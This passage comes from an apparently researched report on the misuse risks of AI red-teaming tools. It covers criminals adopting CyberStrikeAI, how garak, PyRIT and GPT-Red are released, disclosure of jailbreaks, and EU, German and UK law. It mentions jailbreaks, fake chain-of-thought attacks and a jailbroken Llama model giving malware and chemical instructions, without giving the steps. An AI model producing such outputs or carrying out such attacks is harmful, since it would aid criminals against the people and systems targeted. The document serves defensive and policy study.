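No published study appears to have measured how much garak, PyRIT or any similar tool increases attacks on AI systems. To measure this, researchers could give two groups of beginners the same goal and the same number of hours, but let only one group use the tool. Researchers have rarely collected even basic data on costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

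### A hacking tool that criminals adopted

The clearest evidence of harm comes from CyberStrikeAI, which uses AI agents to break into computer networks and doesn't test neural networks. Its front page told users to run it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that criminals used it anyway. In one campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America, it helped attackers go from scouting a network to controlling it completely.

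Italy's cybersecurity agency said that AI agents of this kind let even poorly organised attackers achieve results that used to require skilled people. This claim is stronger than the Cisco logs support, perhaps because the agents plan and carry out the whole attack instead of waiting for instructions.

ThreatBook, the Chinese company that had bought the tool in September 2026, withdrew the open version at the end of November. By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies, and some independent versions stayed online.

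The case shows that criminals will adopt an open attack tool if it does something they want, that a warning won't stop them, and that a developer can't fully withdraw the tool after releasing it. It is weaker evidence about garak, because breaking into a network gives a criminal data to steal or sell, while a garak scan produces a list of bad replies. That difference will shrink as companies let agents send email and make payments.

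Popularity can also make a tool less useful to attackers. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* reports that attackers often take security-testing tools from GitHub and use them unchanged, but that security software detects the well-known ones more often. Similarly, developers can train their models to refuse garak's stored prompts.

### Three ways to release a tool

NVIDIA and Microsoft publish the code of garak and PyRIT, so any company can test its own product, and outsiders can find mistakes in the code, as Brokman and colleagues did with garak's detectors. But neither developer can control who runs the code or which systems they target.

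OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, to keep the malicious abilities it trained into the model away from adversaries. This also means that outsiders can't check GPT-Red's results, and companies that use other models can't test their agents with it. The restriction doesn't keep all of GPT-Red's methods secret, because human contestants also used one of them, fake chain-of-thought attacks.

Fang and colleagues published the code of *Jailbreak Foundry* with a statement that it could help attackers as well as defenders. They call for responsible release practices but don't specify any. The case of CyberStrikeAI suggests that such a statement has little effect on criminals.

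Withholding the code would have offered some protection, but probably not much. Attacks that AI agents rebuilt from the papers alone were weaker than those rebuilt with the original code, but on average they still succeeded on most requests. A criminal with similar agents could therefore rebuild many attacks quickly without the code.

Open release is easier to justify for a collection of known attacks than for a model trained to find new ones. Criminals can already find the known attacks, so q is close to 1 and publishing them does little harm. For an attack that only GPT-Red has found, q may be much lower. Partial release is also possible. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but held back most of the successful attacks.

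### Telling the developer first

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor privately and publishes after a patch is ready. This works well because the flaw is often in a specific place. For example, if a program fails to check the length of a file name, an engineer can add the check and confirm that the old attack fails. Users who install the patch are then safe from that flaw.

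A jailbreak rarely has a single location that the developer can fix. The developer can block the exact prompt, but a reworded version may still work. Retraining lowers the success rate, but not necessarily to zero, and a later version of the model may become vulnerable again. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may also have to notify several companies, because the same attack can work on all their models.

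Telling the developer first can still help, especially when the weakness is in the system around the model. Google added a defence to Gmail's file-type detector after working with Nasr and colleagues. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses GPT-Red found in the office vending machine and says tests of new safeguards are under way.

Dreadnode did not coordinate with Meta before publishing its results on Llama Scout. The paper quoted the model's harmful replies word for word, including code for loading malware and steps for making chemicals. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the work was "intended primarily for awareness and research demonstration". Dheekonda had not checked whether later versions of the model resisted the same attacks.

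Advance notice would have helped less than with a hosted model, because Meta couldn't have fixed the copies people had already downloaded. But Meta could have used the findings in later versions. Describing each reply and reporting its score, instead of printing the reply in full, would also have raised awareness and supported the same conclusions without giving readers the instructions.

### What the law requires and forbids

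The EU AI Act will give some developers a legal reason to run these tests. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but it sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate.

This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains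 that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to specify how developers can comply. Since August 2025, a different rule, Article 55, has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing.

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime to make, obtain or distribute a program designed for unlawful access to data, in preparation for such access. The Federal Constitutional Court said in 2009 that the section covers a program only if its developer made or altered it with criminal use in mind, not merely because criminals could use it. Tools built for testers, such as garak and PyRIT, should therefore normally be lawful.

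Britain's offence is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who supplies a program or data intending it to be used in a computer crime, or believing that such use is likely. A supplier who knows that criminals have adopted a tool therefore runs more legal risk than one who knows only that misuse is possible.

Both offences depend on a further crime, such as unauthorised access to a computer. Jailbreaking an open-weight model on one's own machine doesn't access anyone else's system. Hijacking a stranger's agent so that it forwards private email could well count as unauthorised access. It is less clear whether jailbreaking a hosted model through an ordinary account does, but it may break the company's terms of service, and the company can close the account.

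A tester is legally safest with the owner's permission. Without it, some countries protect well-meaning testers more than others do. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for flaws and report them promptly, provided they follow set rules. In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also refers to security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests a model for biased or offensive replies.
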